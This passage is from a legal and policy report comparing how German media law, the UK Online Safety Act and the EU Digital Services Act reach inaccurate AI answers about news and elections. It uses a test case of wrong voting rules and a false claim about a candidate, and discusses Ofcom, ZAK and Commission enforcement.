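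The treaty's rules for intermediaries apply to services with more than a million users a month in Germany. The duty of journalistic care has no user threshold but covers a different group.

| Rule in the State Media Treaty | Who must follow it | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorised recipient (section 92) | Large media intermediaries | Name someone in Germany who can receive official documents |
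| Transparency (section 93) | Large media intermediaries | Explain the main criteria for selecting and ranking content |
| Non-discrimination (section 94) | Large media intermediaries with strong influence over whether people find journalism | Do not systematically and unfairly disadvantage journalistic services |
| Journalistic care (section 19) | Online services with journalistic and editorial content | Check news for content, origin and truth before publishing it |

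Only the duty of care concerns truth. Google could satisfy the other three by treating publishers fairly and explaining how it chose its links, even if AI Overviews gave false election dates.

The duty of care resembles IPSO's. A provider must check news as carefully as the circumstances require, so an honest mistake isn't automatically a breach. The authorities can enforce this duty against online outlets that don't belong to the German Press Council or another recognised self-regulatory body. In 2021 the Berlin-Brandenburg authority opened proceedings under this rule against KenFM, a website known for conspiracy theories about the coronavirus.

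It is doubtful whether the duty covers an AI assistant. It binds services with what German law calls journalistic-editorial content. Universität Greifswald's *Telemedien* (2026) gives the online press as the typical example. Courts look for signs such as a deliberate selection of topics, regular updating and some professional organisation. Perplexity selects and condenses current reports, which looks a little like editing, but nobody at the company decides which stories matter each day, and it writes about the news only when a user asks. Oster and Busch call for supervisory powers that also reach non-journalistic providers, so they seem to expect many AI search companies to fall outside the category.

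ZAK's phrase "content providers" can therefore mislead. Anyone who publishes online content in Germany has duties such as identifying themselves and protecting minors from harmful material, but only some publishers have to check that what they publish is true. The orders ZAK announced in July did not rest on that duty of care. The authorities could try to apply it to an AI assistant in a later case, and a court would have to decide whether writing about the news on request counts as journalism.

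### Can German authorities regulate Google?

Google has disputed the authorities' right to act since the proceedings began. Heise online reported in January that Google had referred them to the European Commission and the Irish data protection authority instead.

Google runs its European business from Ireland, and under EU law an online service generally follows the rules of the member state where it is based, because it might otherwise face 27 different sets of rules. In November 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this principle to an Austrian law on communication platforms that Google Ireland, Meta and TikTok had challenged. The court held that a member state may not impose general duties on a whole category of online services based elsewhere in the EU. The German rules for intermediaries look vulnerable to the same objection, because they apply to every intermediary above a certain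 size.

The authorities' main public response is that if an AI answer is Google's own content, Google can't rely on the Digital Services Act's protection for intermediaries, and general media law applies. The treaty also covers intermediaries based abroad if they offer their services for use in Germany. The states can also cite the EU's E-Commerce Directive, which allows national measures to defend pluralism. Oster and Busch say EU competition rules can't replace media law because those rules don't share its aim of protecting diversity.

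ZAK's case is stronger for the text of the answers than for the links. A service can lose its protection from liability without becoming subject to a German regulator. The discrimination finding against Google also depends on how it treats links to other people's journalism, the part of AI Overviews that most resembles an ordinary search engine. The Digital Services Act has its own rules for very large search engines, which the Commission supervises. Google can reasonably argue that ZAK relied on the generated text to avoid the EU rules and then applied German rules to conventional search links.

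The principle that protects Google Ireland covers only services based in an EU member state, so it does not protect Perplexity, an American company. If Google wins its appeal on this ground, the German authorities could have more power over Perplexity, a small company, than over the largest search engine in the country.

### The reform that the states are planning

The German states are already changing the treaty, though mostly for other reasons. A new agreement, the Digital Media State Treaty, was before several state parliaments in the summer of 2026. According to a notice to Schleswig-Holstein's parliament, the agreement mainly puts EU law into effect, including the European Media Freedom Act and the rules on political advertising. The version before Berlin's parliament also covers the EU's AI Act and sets out which duties under these laws the state media authorities will supervise. It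 also gives the authorities a legal basis for using KIVI, an AI tool that helps them search for illegal content online.

Oster and Busch want the states to go further by creating a separate legal category for AI search engines, which would end the awkward practice of treating one service under two sets of rules. Companies in this category would be responsible for their own content. They would have to name and link to their sources, explain how they choose and rank them, treat journalistic services fairly, make especially trustworthy providers easy to find, and have an authorised recipient in Germany. But most of these duties again concern sources and visibility. Companies would be responsible for false answers but would not have to measure how often they occur or make them less frequent.

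### How media law would treat the test case

If a British television channel told viewers that they needed no identification to vote, it would have to correct the mistake on air, and Ofcom could find a breach of the duty of due accuracy. If a newspaper made the same mistake, IPSO could order it to print a correction. The correction would probably come before either regulator had finished its work, because viewers, rival journalists or election officials would notice the mistake within hours. Ofcom's Code and the press codes don't apply when an AI assistant gives the same answer, and there may be nobody in a position to notice the mistake.

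These rules wouldn't help the broadcaster that the assistant credits either. Its own report was correct, so it has nothing to correct on air, and it can't use a press code against a company that never signed one.

In Germany, ZAK would treat the false answer as the AI company's own words. It could ask how the service had selected the broadcaster's report, and whether the answer had moved links to journalism out of view. In the test case the service picked a good source and linked to it, so it might pass both checks. The company would also meet Oster and Busch's proposed duty to name and link to its sources, although the source it named had reported the opposite. An authority could act on the mistake itself only by persuading a court that the assistant is a journalistic service with a duty to check its facts, which it would be unlikely to do within the week before the election.

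The candidate whom the assistant falsely calls a convicted fraudster has a better chance. If the answer counts as the AI company's own statement, the candidate doesn't need a media regulator and can ask a civil court to stop the company from repeating it, as the companies in the Munich case did.

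## The UK Online Safety Act and Ofcom's limited powers over false information

Ofcom also regulates online services under the Online Safety Act 2023, with far heavier penalties than in broadcasting. It can fine a company up to 10% of its global revenue and can ask a court to make other firms block access to a service. Most assistants that people use for news fall within the Act, but almost none of the duties it imposes concern whether an answer is true.

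### Which assistants the Act covers

Parliament passed the Act almost a year after ChatGPT's release, but its categories come from earlier debates about social media and search. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act applies to three kinds of service: user-to-user services, where people share content with one another; search services, which let people search more than one website or database; and services that publish pornography. The Act covers a chatbot if it fits one of these definitions or is part of a service that does.

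| Service | Covered? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Search, including AI Overviews | Yes | Search service |
| Assistant that searches several websites | Yes | Search service |
| Chatbot built into a social network | Yes | Part of a user-to-user service |
| One-to-one chatbot that answers only from its training | No, unless it can generate pornography | Fits none of the definitions |

The Act covers ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity because they can all search the web. This is an odd test for news, however, because it excludes chatbots that rely on their training alone, which are more likely to give last year's voting rules.

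If someone copies an assistant's answer into a social media post, the platform has the same duties under the Act as if a person had written the text.

### Whether the duties reach the answer itself

Even when an assistant is in scope, the Act's duties may not apply to the sentences it writes. Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, points out that a search service's duties concern "search content", meaning what people may encounter in search results. The Act defines those results as content presented in response to a search request "made by the user". When someone asks an assistant a question, software writes the search queries, so it isn't clear that the user has made a search request. If the user has, the regulated content is probably the pages the search finds rather than the model's account of them.

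The UK Government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) treats chatbots that search the live internet as already regulated, but does not specify which part of an answer the Act's duties cover.

The German media authorities argued that an AI answer is Google's own content, which strengthened their case against the company. The same argument would weaken Ofcom's position in the UK, because the Online Safety Act mainly covers companies that host other people's content or help users find it.

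### Illegal content and harm to children

The Act's main duties concern process. As Woodhouse (2026) explains in *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for MPs, companies must have systems to protect all users from illegal content and to protect children from some legal content that is harmful to them, such as material encouraging self-harm or serious violence. Ofcom writes codes of practice that describe suitable measures. Ofcom can't resolve individual complaints, but it uses them to judge whether a service is doing enough. The duties on illegal content have applied since March 2025.

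A false statement about voting rules is usually legal, however, and it isn't among the kinds of content from which services must protect children.

The government originally planned broader regulation. In 2019 it proposed that companies should help users judge how reliable information was, limit the spread of harmful disinformation and make trustworthy news easier to find. Its draft bill of 2021 would have let Ofcom regulate lawful content that risked significant physical or psychological harm to adults, which was expected to include some disinformation. Ministers dropped the powers over "legal but harmful" content in late 2022, after critics called them a threat to free speech, and Parliament passed the Act without them. The draft bill would have suited AI answers poorly anyway, because some of the harm they can cause, such as making someone miss the chance to vote, is not obviously physical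 or psychological.

### When a falsehood is a crime

Ofcom's powers do extend to false information that amounts to a criminal offence. The two most relevant offences are false communications and foreign interference.

The Act created the false communications offence, which has been in force since 31 January 2024, according to Antoniou of the University of Essex. Under *Part 10 Communications offences*, a person commits the offence if they send a message they know to be false, intend it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience, and have no reasonable excuse. Companies can also commit it, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley. Taylor Wessing (2024), also a law firm, says the offence covers disinformation but not misinformation, and expects prosecutors to struggle to prove that a sender knew a message was false. The Free Speech Union, which campaigns against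 the offence, counts 23 prosecutions.

An assistant's accidental error doesn't meet these conditions. A computer program can't commit a crime, and when a service has to judge whether a bot's output is illegal, the Act requires it to consider the state of mind of whoever controls the bot. Nobody at the AI company sees the answer before the voter does, so nobody there knows it is false. That might change if someone reports the error and the company doesn't correct it, but carelessness still isn't an intention to harm anyone. However, a user who asks an assistant to write a hoax and then posts it to frighten people could be guilty.

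The National Security Act 2023 makes foreign interference an offence. This includes misrepresentation intended to manipulate how people take part in politics, though recklessness can be enough. But the offence requires a link to a foreign power, such as acting on a foreign government's behalf or intending to benefit one. An American company isn't doing either of these things when its assistant gets a British voting rule wrong.

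The Online Safety Act makes foreign interference a priority offence, so services must take proactive measures against it. The offence matters more for the pages that assistants retrieve. If a foreign state sets up fake news sites to influence a British election, the pages may be illegal content, and a search service should reduce the risk that users come across them. It is less clear whether a company has the same duty when its assistant only paraphrases such a page.

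Ofcom would also need help to identify these sites. According to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026), Ofcom wrote in February that much of the expertise on foreign interference lies outside both the regulator and the companies, and that the response must involve government and the intelligence services.

The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news* reports that researchers want Ofcom to use its rules on fraudulent advertising against websites that publish false news for money. One example is Channel3Now, which published a false name for the suspect in the 2024 Southport murders and carried articles that AI had repackaged to look more credible. Cutting off these sites' income might leave fewer inaccurate pages for AI assistants to find, but it would not stop a model from misreading an accurate page.

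### What changed after the Grok scandal

At the start of 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexual images of real people, including children, and sharing them on the social network X. Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained the Act's limits in an update. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X*, Ofcom could investigate how X had handled the images, because X is a user-to-user service, but not their creation in the standalone Grok app.

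Later that month the government said it would close this gap, and on 2 March it tabled an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. The ministers responsible said in their *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) that the Act had an "uneven application" to generative AI. The amendment let a minister bring the remaining AI services under the Act through regulations that both Houses of Parliament must approve.

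Many members of the House of Lords thought this too weak. On 18 March they voted for a criminal offence covering unsafe chatbots, punishable by up to five years in prison, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Creation of criminal offense for unsafe AI chatbots gets UK lawmakers' backing*. The government offered instead to report by the end of the year on what it had done. Baroness Kidron, who had led the campaign for stronger rules, called this "process not action", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). The bill became law on 29 April and included the government's power, which is now section 216A of the Online Safety Act.

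Regulations under section 216A may give AI companies duties like those that other services already have, and may let Ofcom demand information from them and enforce the rules. But a minister may make these regulations only to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI to commit or assist priority offences. Such regulations therefore cannot cover lawful falsehoods. The Act could apply to a chatbot that answers only from its training without requiring its answers about an election to be accurate.

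The limit on Ofcom's powers also excludes more serious matters than wrong polling advice. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) warns that chatbots can give dangerous but legal advice, which is a particular risk for children. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act partly addresses this by letting ministers restrict children's access to particular services and features.

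The new power didn't change the rules by itself. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) described chatbots as "set to be" brought under the rules on illegal content, and in June Ofcom was still helping the government prepare the regulations. Ministers' announcements in August and September were about children. The main one in August was a ban on social media for under-16s from spring 2027 (Illingworth, *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer*, 2026). In September the minister Lisa Nandy promised legislation to stop children's devices from being used to take, share or view nude images (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026).

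### Advice, research and recommendations

When ministers dropped the powers over lawful content, they kept a plan for a committee to advise Ofcom on disinformation and misinformation. It is now called the Online Information Advisory Committee. In *Disinformation and misinformation must remain the primary focus of Ofcom's Committee*, Full Fact complained that the new name did not mention disinformation or misinformation. The committee's first advice, in November 2025, concerned false financial content and fraud, according to MLex's *Online platforms in UK should strengthen fraud measures, advisory body says* (2025).

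In its October 2026 report, which the Act requires, the Online Information Advisory Committee (2026) describes Ofcom's role in this area as "narrow" and warns that overreacting to false information may be more dangerous than the information itself. It also suggests replacing "disinformation" and "misinformation" with "deceptions and mistakes". In its view, asking what Ofcom is doing about online misinformation is much like asking what it is doing about people making mistakes on the internet.

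That comparison works for someone who repeats a rumour but is less convincing for an AI company. The company can test its product before an election and estimate how often it is wrong, which nobody can do for the public at large. One fault in the product can also mislead thousands of people who never speak to each other.

In its AI plan for 2026/27, Ofcom (2026) recognised that AI can cause harm without any malicious use, through "unintentional inaccuracies which can reduce trust in content, especially news". It is responding mostly with research into how generative AI changes search, with technical support from its own testing laboratory, and into how chatbots' use of language affects people's trust in them. In the same plan, Ofcom describes "a bias against intervention" and says it intervenes where it has a specific statutory duty. It has no such duty for the accuracy of AI answers.

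Ofcom comes closest to setting a standard for AI answers about news in *How to promote Media Literacy* (2026), ten recommendations published in June for broadcasters, online platforms and generative AI services. It expects chatbots to give users context about content and its sources, and says "visible citations to reliable sources" will help. It also suggests that services link to authoritative material at important moments. For an assistant, that could mean referring users who ask about voting to the Electoral Commission.

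The law required Ofcom to write these recommendations, but companies don't have to follow them. Ofcom will report on which services have adopted them before it revises them in 2029. A public report might embarrass a company that ignores them.

Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs on 20 October that Ofcom may ask the government for new powers when it reaches the limits of the Act (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He was talking about online safety in general and gave a suicide forum as an example, so he wasn't proposing that Ofcom regulate AI news. He also said that Ofcom had gained 450 staff for online safety but would need more resources, particularly to enforce the social media ban.

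### Should Parliament widen the Act?

In July 2025 MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called for a wider law, saying the Act was out of date because it didn't deal adequately with generative AI. Mondaq's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* reports that they also wanted proportionate restrictions on the spread of misinformation identified by fact-checkers, without censoring lawful expression. Ministers accepted that misinformation was a serious risk but declined to extend the Act explicitly to generative AI platforms, according to Briefly's *Government risks further harm if it fails to act on viral misinformation*. They changed their position on chatbots after the Grok scandal, but only for illegal content.

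The MPs' proposal on fact-checked claims would do little about assistants, because fact-checkers mostly look at claims that many people have seen.

Other arguments for widening the Act are stronger. Full Fact (2026) expects AI search tools and chatbots to be a common way into political information by the next general election, and Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) puts use among adults at two thirds. The Act also provides most of what a process duty needs, including risk assessments, codes of practice and large fines. Adding a duty to test assistants on election questions and publish the results would take Parliament far less time than setting up a new regulator.

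Rei-Anderson thinks the Act is poorly suited to chatbots, because Parliament designed it to limit how content spreads. Services must consider how easily, quickly and widely content may be "disseminated", and a platform can respond by removing a post or showing it to fewer people. Neither step helps once a chatbot's user has read its answer. If Ofcom read the duties as requiring companies to monitor conversations, users would lose privacy. Websites that host AI models for download might have to examine every model.

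Rei-Anderson wrote about sexual deepfakes, for which data protection law offers another remedy. That law doesn't help with a false claim about voting rules, which contains no personal data. In other respects the objection is stronger for news, because criminal law already defines illegal images, while an accuracy duty would need a new definition of an error.

Parliament should also be wary of using section 216A as a model. It lets ministers rewrite parts of the Act by regulation, and Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* quotes a critic who objected to such wide-ranging powers. A similar power over false information would be more dangerous, since a minister could change the rules on AI answers about politics shortly before an election. Any accuracy duty should be in the Act itself, so that changing it requires a vote on a full bill.

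These are good reasons not to stretch the existing duties on illegal content to cover accuracy. They are weaker reasons to oppose a separate, narrow duty that uses the Act's procedures without changing its categories. However, the timing is poor because Woodhouse expects the present Act to be fully in force only by mid-2027, and a House of Lords committee is still examining whether it works in its inquiry *The Online Safety Act: implementation and impact*.

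### The test case under the Online Safety Act

The assistant linked to the broadcaster's report, which means it had searched the web, so in the UK it would probably count as a search service. Its provider would have to assess the risk of illegal content. But telling voters that they need no identification isn't illegal when nobody intended to mislead them, so the provider wouldn't have breached any duty, even if thousands of people got the same answer. A voter could complain to Ofcom, but Ofcom couldn't rule on the complaint or order a correction.

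The answer would even look good under the media literacy recommendations, because it had a visible citation to a reliable source.

The candidate whom the assistant calls a convicted fraudster would get no more help from Ofcom. Defamation is a matter for the civil courts, and the Act's duties on illegal content concern crimes. Election law makes it an offence to publish a false statement about a candidate's character or conduct, but only if the publisher intends to affect the result, and an AI company whose model invented the conviction had no such intention. If a foreign government had planted the story on a fake news site and the assistant had found it there, Ofcom could at least ask what the company had done to keep that site out of its search results.

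## The EU Digital Services Act and its duty to assess systemic risks

The European Commission has wider powers than Ofcom over mistakes that break no law. The EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to look for ways their services could damage society and to reduce those dangers, even where the content is legal. The Act calls these dangers systemic risks, and they include harm to elections and media pluralism.

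The Digital Services Act requires the companies it covers to follow a process for assessing systemic risks, and breaches can bring heavy fines. The duty already covers Google's AI Overviews and will cover ChatGPT from the turn of the year. But the Act doesn't set a standard for how accurate an answer must be, so each company makes the initial decision about how much error is acceptable.

### How ChatGPT came to count as a search engine

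The strictest duties apply only to services that the Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission (2023) published the first list less than five months after ChatGPT's release. It contained 17 platforms and two search engines, Google Search and Bing. At the time, Agence Europe quoted an official as saying that the Act would cover systems such as ChatGPT where companies linked them with Google, Bing or YouTube.

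OpenAI later added web search to ChatGPT. In October 2025 it disclosed that this search function averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE) on 31 August 2026, by which time the declared figure had reached 159.1 million. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, gives 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Bing, and notes that the companies supply these counts themselves.

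ChatGPT's user numbers were not in doubt, but it was unclear whether it met the Act's definition of an online search engine. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the definition as "an intermediary service" that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and "returns results in any format". ChatGPT can search the web, and "any format" seems broad enough to include prose. But an intermediary normally carries information that other people supply, whereas ChatGPT writes its own sentences. João Pedro Quintais, who teaches law at the University of Amsterdam, describes it as part search engine, part platform and part something closer to a publisher, according to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*.

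The Act doesn't settle the point. It divides intermediaries into three kinds, depending on whether they transmit, temporarily store or host other people's information. As Lorente and Gardhouse point out in *Between Search and Platform* (2026), it doesn't assign search engines to any of the three. In Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi tried to fit ChatGPT into the hosting category because it stores users' feedback. This argument is strained because storing what a user types doesn't make ChatGPT's answer other people's information. Their appeal to the law's purpose is stronger. People use ChatGPT to find things out from the web, as they use Google, and the Act exists to deal with the risks this creates at large scale.

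The European Commission explains its reasoning in a few lines of a public announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It describes ChatGPT as a system that responds to queries "including by searching the web", and therefore as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. OpenAI would have found it hard to object. Its own reports under the Act had treated ChatGPT as a search engine since 2024, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

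Despite an apparent conflict, the designation is probably compatible with the German ruling in July that AI search engines and chatbots are content providers, because a company can be liable for its own content and still have a search engine's duties. The Next Web argues that the other available label, "platform", would have helped OpenAI more, because it implies that a chatbot's answers are third-party material.

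### Whether the Act covers chat without search

ChatGPT often answers without searching, and it is unclear whether the new duties cover those answers. The Commission designated "ChatGPT" without qualification, but did so because of its search function. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* concludes that the Act might apply to the search features only or to the whole service. The Next Web, summarising a Politico report, says that a request to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the Act, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. The Commission had not published the text of its decision when The Next Web's article appeared in early September.

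Applying the Act only to answers that use a search would be awkward for news. ChatGPT's software can determine whether a question triggers a search, so two voters could ask the same question but only one might get an answer that the Act covers. The UK's Online Safety Act has much the same gap.

Vermeulen and Lemoine offer a way around this problem. Companies must assess risks from their service "and its related systems", and the chat function may well be one. Even if it isn't, OpenAI can't properly assess its search answers without examining the model that generates them. The Commission appears to favour this wider reading, because it claims in its announcement that it can investigate both the service and "any related system".

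Google told the Italian regulator that AI Overviews and AI Mode, a more conversational form of search, are features of Google Search and not separate services. With this position, Google can more easily argue that national authorities should leave both features to the Commission, but it also concedes that the Act's strictest duties apply to them. Anthropic's Claude, Perplexity and the standalone Gemini app were not on the Commission's list of 28 very large services at the end of August, so these duties don't apply to them.

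### When OpenAI's duties begin

Sources differ on the deadline. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* gives the end of December, and the Commission's release says "by January 2027".

Article 33(6) of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, starts the duties four months after the Commission notifies the company. The end-of-November date is therefore wrong, because it is only three months after the announcement. If the Commission notified OpenAI on the day of the announcement, the four months end on 31 December 2026, and a notification a few days later would move the date into early January. The other two deadlines therefore both refer to the turn of the year, by which time OpenAI must have finished its first risk assessment.

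The public will probably wait much longer to read the assessment. The Act lets a company delay publishing it until three months after receiving the auditor's report, and the first audit can take a year.

### Which risks could include wrong answers about news

Article 34 requires companies to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks at least once a year. It lists them under four points.

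| Point | What the company must consider | A wrong answer that might count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | Spread of illegal content | A false accusation that national law prohibits |
| (b) | Fundamental rights, including freedom of information and media pluralism | Crediting broadcasters with claims they never made |
| (c) | Civic discourse, elections and public security | Wrong voting rules, dates or candidates |
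| (d) | Public health, minors, wellbeing and gender-based violence | Out-of-date advice about a vaccine |

Points (b) and (c) matter most for news. An assistant that gives wrong polling dates can affect an election directly. Media pluralism fits less closely, but it covers the argument that AI answers take readers and income from publishers, and probably also the damage to a broadcaster's reputation when an assistant attributes invented statements to it.

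Errors that break no law can count under all of these risks except (a). Under the Act's preamble, companies should look at legal information that contributes to the listed risks, including "misleading or deceptive content".

Even so, a single lawful error does not breach the duty, because the duty concerns process, and the Commission does not rule on individual statements. According to Tech Policy Press, the first official report on systemic risks repeatedly stressed that the Act does not involve rulings on individual social media posts.

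Errors become a systemic risk when they reach enough people. If 1% of ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users asked it how to vote in the month before a European election, and 1% of those got a wrong answer, about 16,000 people would be affected. OpenAI would have trouble claiming that it had assessed the risk diligently if it had never tried to estimate such a figure.

Companies must also repeat the assessment before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Slaughter and May, a law firm, expects this to be harder for AI companies than for traditional platforms, because AI products change quickly and the companies have little guidance. A new model can change the error rate without adding any feature a user would notice. If the Commission treats a new model as a new "functionality", OpenAI will have to assess risks several times a year. Otherwise, each yearly assessment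 may describe a model that the company has already replaced.

### What companies must do about the risks

Article 35 requires companies to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures and to consider how those measures affect free expression. The second requirement is a reason not to refuse every question about politics.

The Commission's March 2024 guidelines on elections come closest to an accuracy standard. They recommend that large services with generative AI base election answers on official information where possible, make sure that citations don't misrepresent their sources, and warn users that answers may contain errors. They also recommend that companies measure the accuracy of their election answers, but they set no target score. The guidelines aren't binding, but a company that ignores them must be able to show that its own measures work equally well.

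The EU's code on disinformation is less useful here because most of its commitments concern campaigns that people run. Signatories promise, for example, to cut off advertising money, act against fake accounts and work with fact-checkers. These measures do little to stop a model from misreading a correct news report. Google, Microsoft and others first signed the code when it was voluntary. Since July 2025 it has been a code of conduct under the Act, so auditors check whether signatories keep the commitments they accepted.

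The Commission has already treated AI errors as a possible systemic risk. In May 2024, three weeks before the European Parliament elections, it ordered Microsoft to hand over internal documents about the generative AI features in Bing. The risks it named included "hallucinations", meaning statements a model makes up, and the possibility of such features misleading voters.

Google described its precautions for AI Overviews to the Italian regulator AGCOM in January 2026. It said that the feature uses Google Search's existing ranking systems to choose sources, that it doesn't appear for every search, and that human and automated checks help keep answers accurate and safe. AGCOM's published decision includes no figure for how often those checks fail, which a regulator would need to tell whether they work.

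A familiar complaint about risk assessments under the Act is that they lack data on whether companies' measures work. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, made this criticism after the first round. *From First to Second Iteration*, their later review of how large services assess risks to elections and public debate, uses measurable results as one of its four tests. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), where national regulators work with the Commission, hasn't provided the missing data. In its second yearly report, published in July, the Board describes what companies do about each risk but declines to call any of it good practice.

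### Who checks a company's account

Article 37 requires the company to pay for a yearly independent audit of whether it has met its duties under the Act. The audit can reveal that a risk assessment left out elections. It is less likely to establish, for example, that 3% of answers about elections were wrong and that 3% is too many, because the Act sets no maximum error rate for the auditor to apply.

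Researchers' access to data under Article 40 may turn out to be more valuable. The article lets researchers, including those at nonprofits, collect whatever is publicly accessible on a service. For a social network that means posts, but conversations with ChatGPT are mostly private, so researchers would learn little more than they could by asking it questions themselves. Article 40(4) also lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request a company's internal data to study systemic risks. These data, which the EBU's journalists and the Stanford team did not have, could in principle show what users ask before an election, how often searches return nothing useful, and what error rates the company has measured.

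AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated systems, tried this second route within days of its opening in October 2025. The month before, according to its *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, the group had found several AI Overviews that still named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor, though Friedrich Merz had replaced him in May. AlgorithmWatch asked Google how many people still visit websites after a search and how many only read the summary. The answer concerns pluralism and won't show how often the summaries are wrong, but a similar request could ask for Google's own accuracy tests.

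The route opened 20 months late. AlgorithmWatch had made another request in February 2024, about chatbots and that June's European elections, but the procedure for handling it took effect only 16 months after the vote. The start was also slow in Germany, where applicants withdrew six of the eight requests that the regulator received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land. A company can also resist a request on grounds of commercial secrecy, and the regulator then tries to find a solution. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was using vetted access to study AI Overviews.

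### The complaints about AI Overviews

An alliance of German media and digital organisations made the first large complaint under the Act in September 2025. Its members included the newspaper publishers' association BDZV, the journalists' union DJV and AlgorithmWatch (Brooker, 2025, *German media groups file complaint against Google AI Overviews*). The alliance complained to the Federal Network Agency, which enforces the Act in Germany, and asked the Commission to open proceedings. Its main charge was that Google's AI Overviews are a "traffic killer" that answers users' questions with publishers' work and keeps them from clicking through. The alliance also raised misinformation, but as a secondary concern.

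AlgorithmWatch noticed soon afterwards that AI Overviews were appearing less often in political searches, but it couldn't tell whether Google was responding to the complaint. If Google was, the complaint changed the product within weeks, without any decision from a regulator.

On 16 October 2025, FIEG, the federation of Italian newspaper publishers, complained about Google's AI Overviews to AGCOM, the communications regulator that enforces the Act in Italy. According to AGCOM's *Delibera n. 104/26/CONS* (2026), FIEG argued that AI Overviews reduce the range of sources people see, threaten small publishers, and don't reveal how Google selects sources. It also argued that the summaries spread errors and made-up information that users can't easily check.

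AGCOM asked Google for information in November. Google replied in January that AGCOM had no legal basis for asking, then answered anyway "in a spirit of loyal cooperation and good faith". It denied that FIEG had shown any breach, and said the features lead people to content they wouldn't otherwise have found and send publishers valuable traffic. AGCOM held hearings and was not fully persuaded. It accepted data from the publishers showing that AI summaries make people significantly less likely to visit the original sites. It also noted that Google includes AI Overviews in ordinary search without users choosing them.

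On 29 April 2026 AGCOM asked the European Commission to assess the case, as a national regulator can do when it suspects a very large service of breaching its special duties. AGCOM made the request under the articles on risk assessment, mitigation and the transparency of recommendations. According to its decision, the German regulator had already sent a similar request. AGCOM's main stated reason for the referral was concern about pluralism, though the file also includes the errors that FIEG complained of.

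Burnod (2026) reports in *Google AI Overview* that French publishers followed on 30 October with a complaint to the Commission about AI Overviews and AI Mode. Such a complaint can rest on competition law as well as the Digital Services Act.

The Commission has been slow to respond under the Act. None of the investigations, preliminary findings and fines that PPC Land listed at the end of August concerned AI Overviews. The Commission's visible work on them has been in a separate competition case, for which it asked publishers over the summer whether Google's opt-out from AI search was useful (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*).

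### How long an investigation takes

If the Commission suspects a breach, it can demand information, open formal proceedings and send the company preliminary findings. The company may then reply before the Commission decides. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Act sets no deadline for these steps, and Schaal and colleagues put the usual length of an investigation at 18 to 24 months.

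The most instructive case so far is against Temu, a Chinese shopping platform that the Commission designated in May 2024. The Commission opened proceedings that October, issued preliminary findings in July 2025 and fined Temu €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks of illegal products properly. The Commission can therefore impose a large fine for a poor risk assessment without ruling on each product listed. The same reasoning could apply to a search engine that had never tested its answers about elections.

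The Temu case is only partly comparable to errors in AI answers about news. The Commission could judge whether Temu had underestimated how many illegal products it was selling because the law defines which products are illegal. No law defines what counts as an error in a news answer or how many errors are acceptable, and a company would contest in court any definition the Commission chose.

The Commission would also be deciding this as a political body. Schaal and colleagues think its double role as the EU's executive and the Act's main enforcer is the system's weakest point, particularly while the US government is threatening trade measures over European rules for American companies. They were concerned about pressure from Washington, but a ruling on what an assistant told voters would also bring pressure from European governments, since some of them would have won or lost the election.

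### Could the Commission set a standard?

The Digital Services Act is the only regime considered so far that covers lawful errors across a whole service, gives outsiders a legal route to internal evidence and has fines large enough to worry Google. These are the right powers for a problem that consists of many small mistakes.

The weakness of this duty is that companies assess themselves first. *Governing platforms through corporate risk management* (Griffin, 2025) describes the values that companies must protect under the Act as vaguely defined and contestable. For example, one company could reasonably take protecting "civic discourse" to mean keeping foreign propaganda out of its answers, while another could take it to mean giving correct polling dates. Both could write long, sincere assessments, but no one could compare them.

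The Commission could fix part of this without a new law. Liberties and EPD think it has now seen enough assessments to decide how they should be structured and what data they should include. It could ask every search engine company for the same figures: error rates on election questions in every official language, the share of citations that support the sentence they follow, and the share of questions refused. Companies would then be easier to compare, and the Commission wouldn't have to rule on any single answer. Somebody independent would need to write the questions, because a company could make its own test easy.

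Its enforcement priorities may lie elsewhere, however. The Board's latest report opens with the protection of minors, which is also the first priority in its work plan. The report's discussion of minors names sexual deepfakes and harm to young people's mental health as the dangers of generative AI.

### The test case under the Digital Services Act

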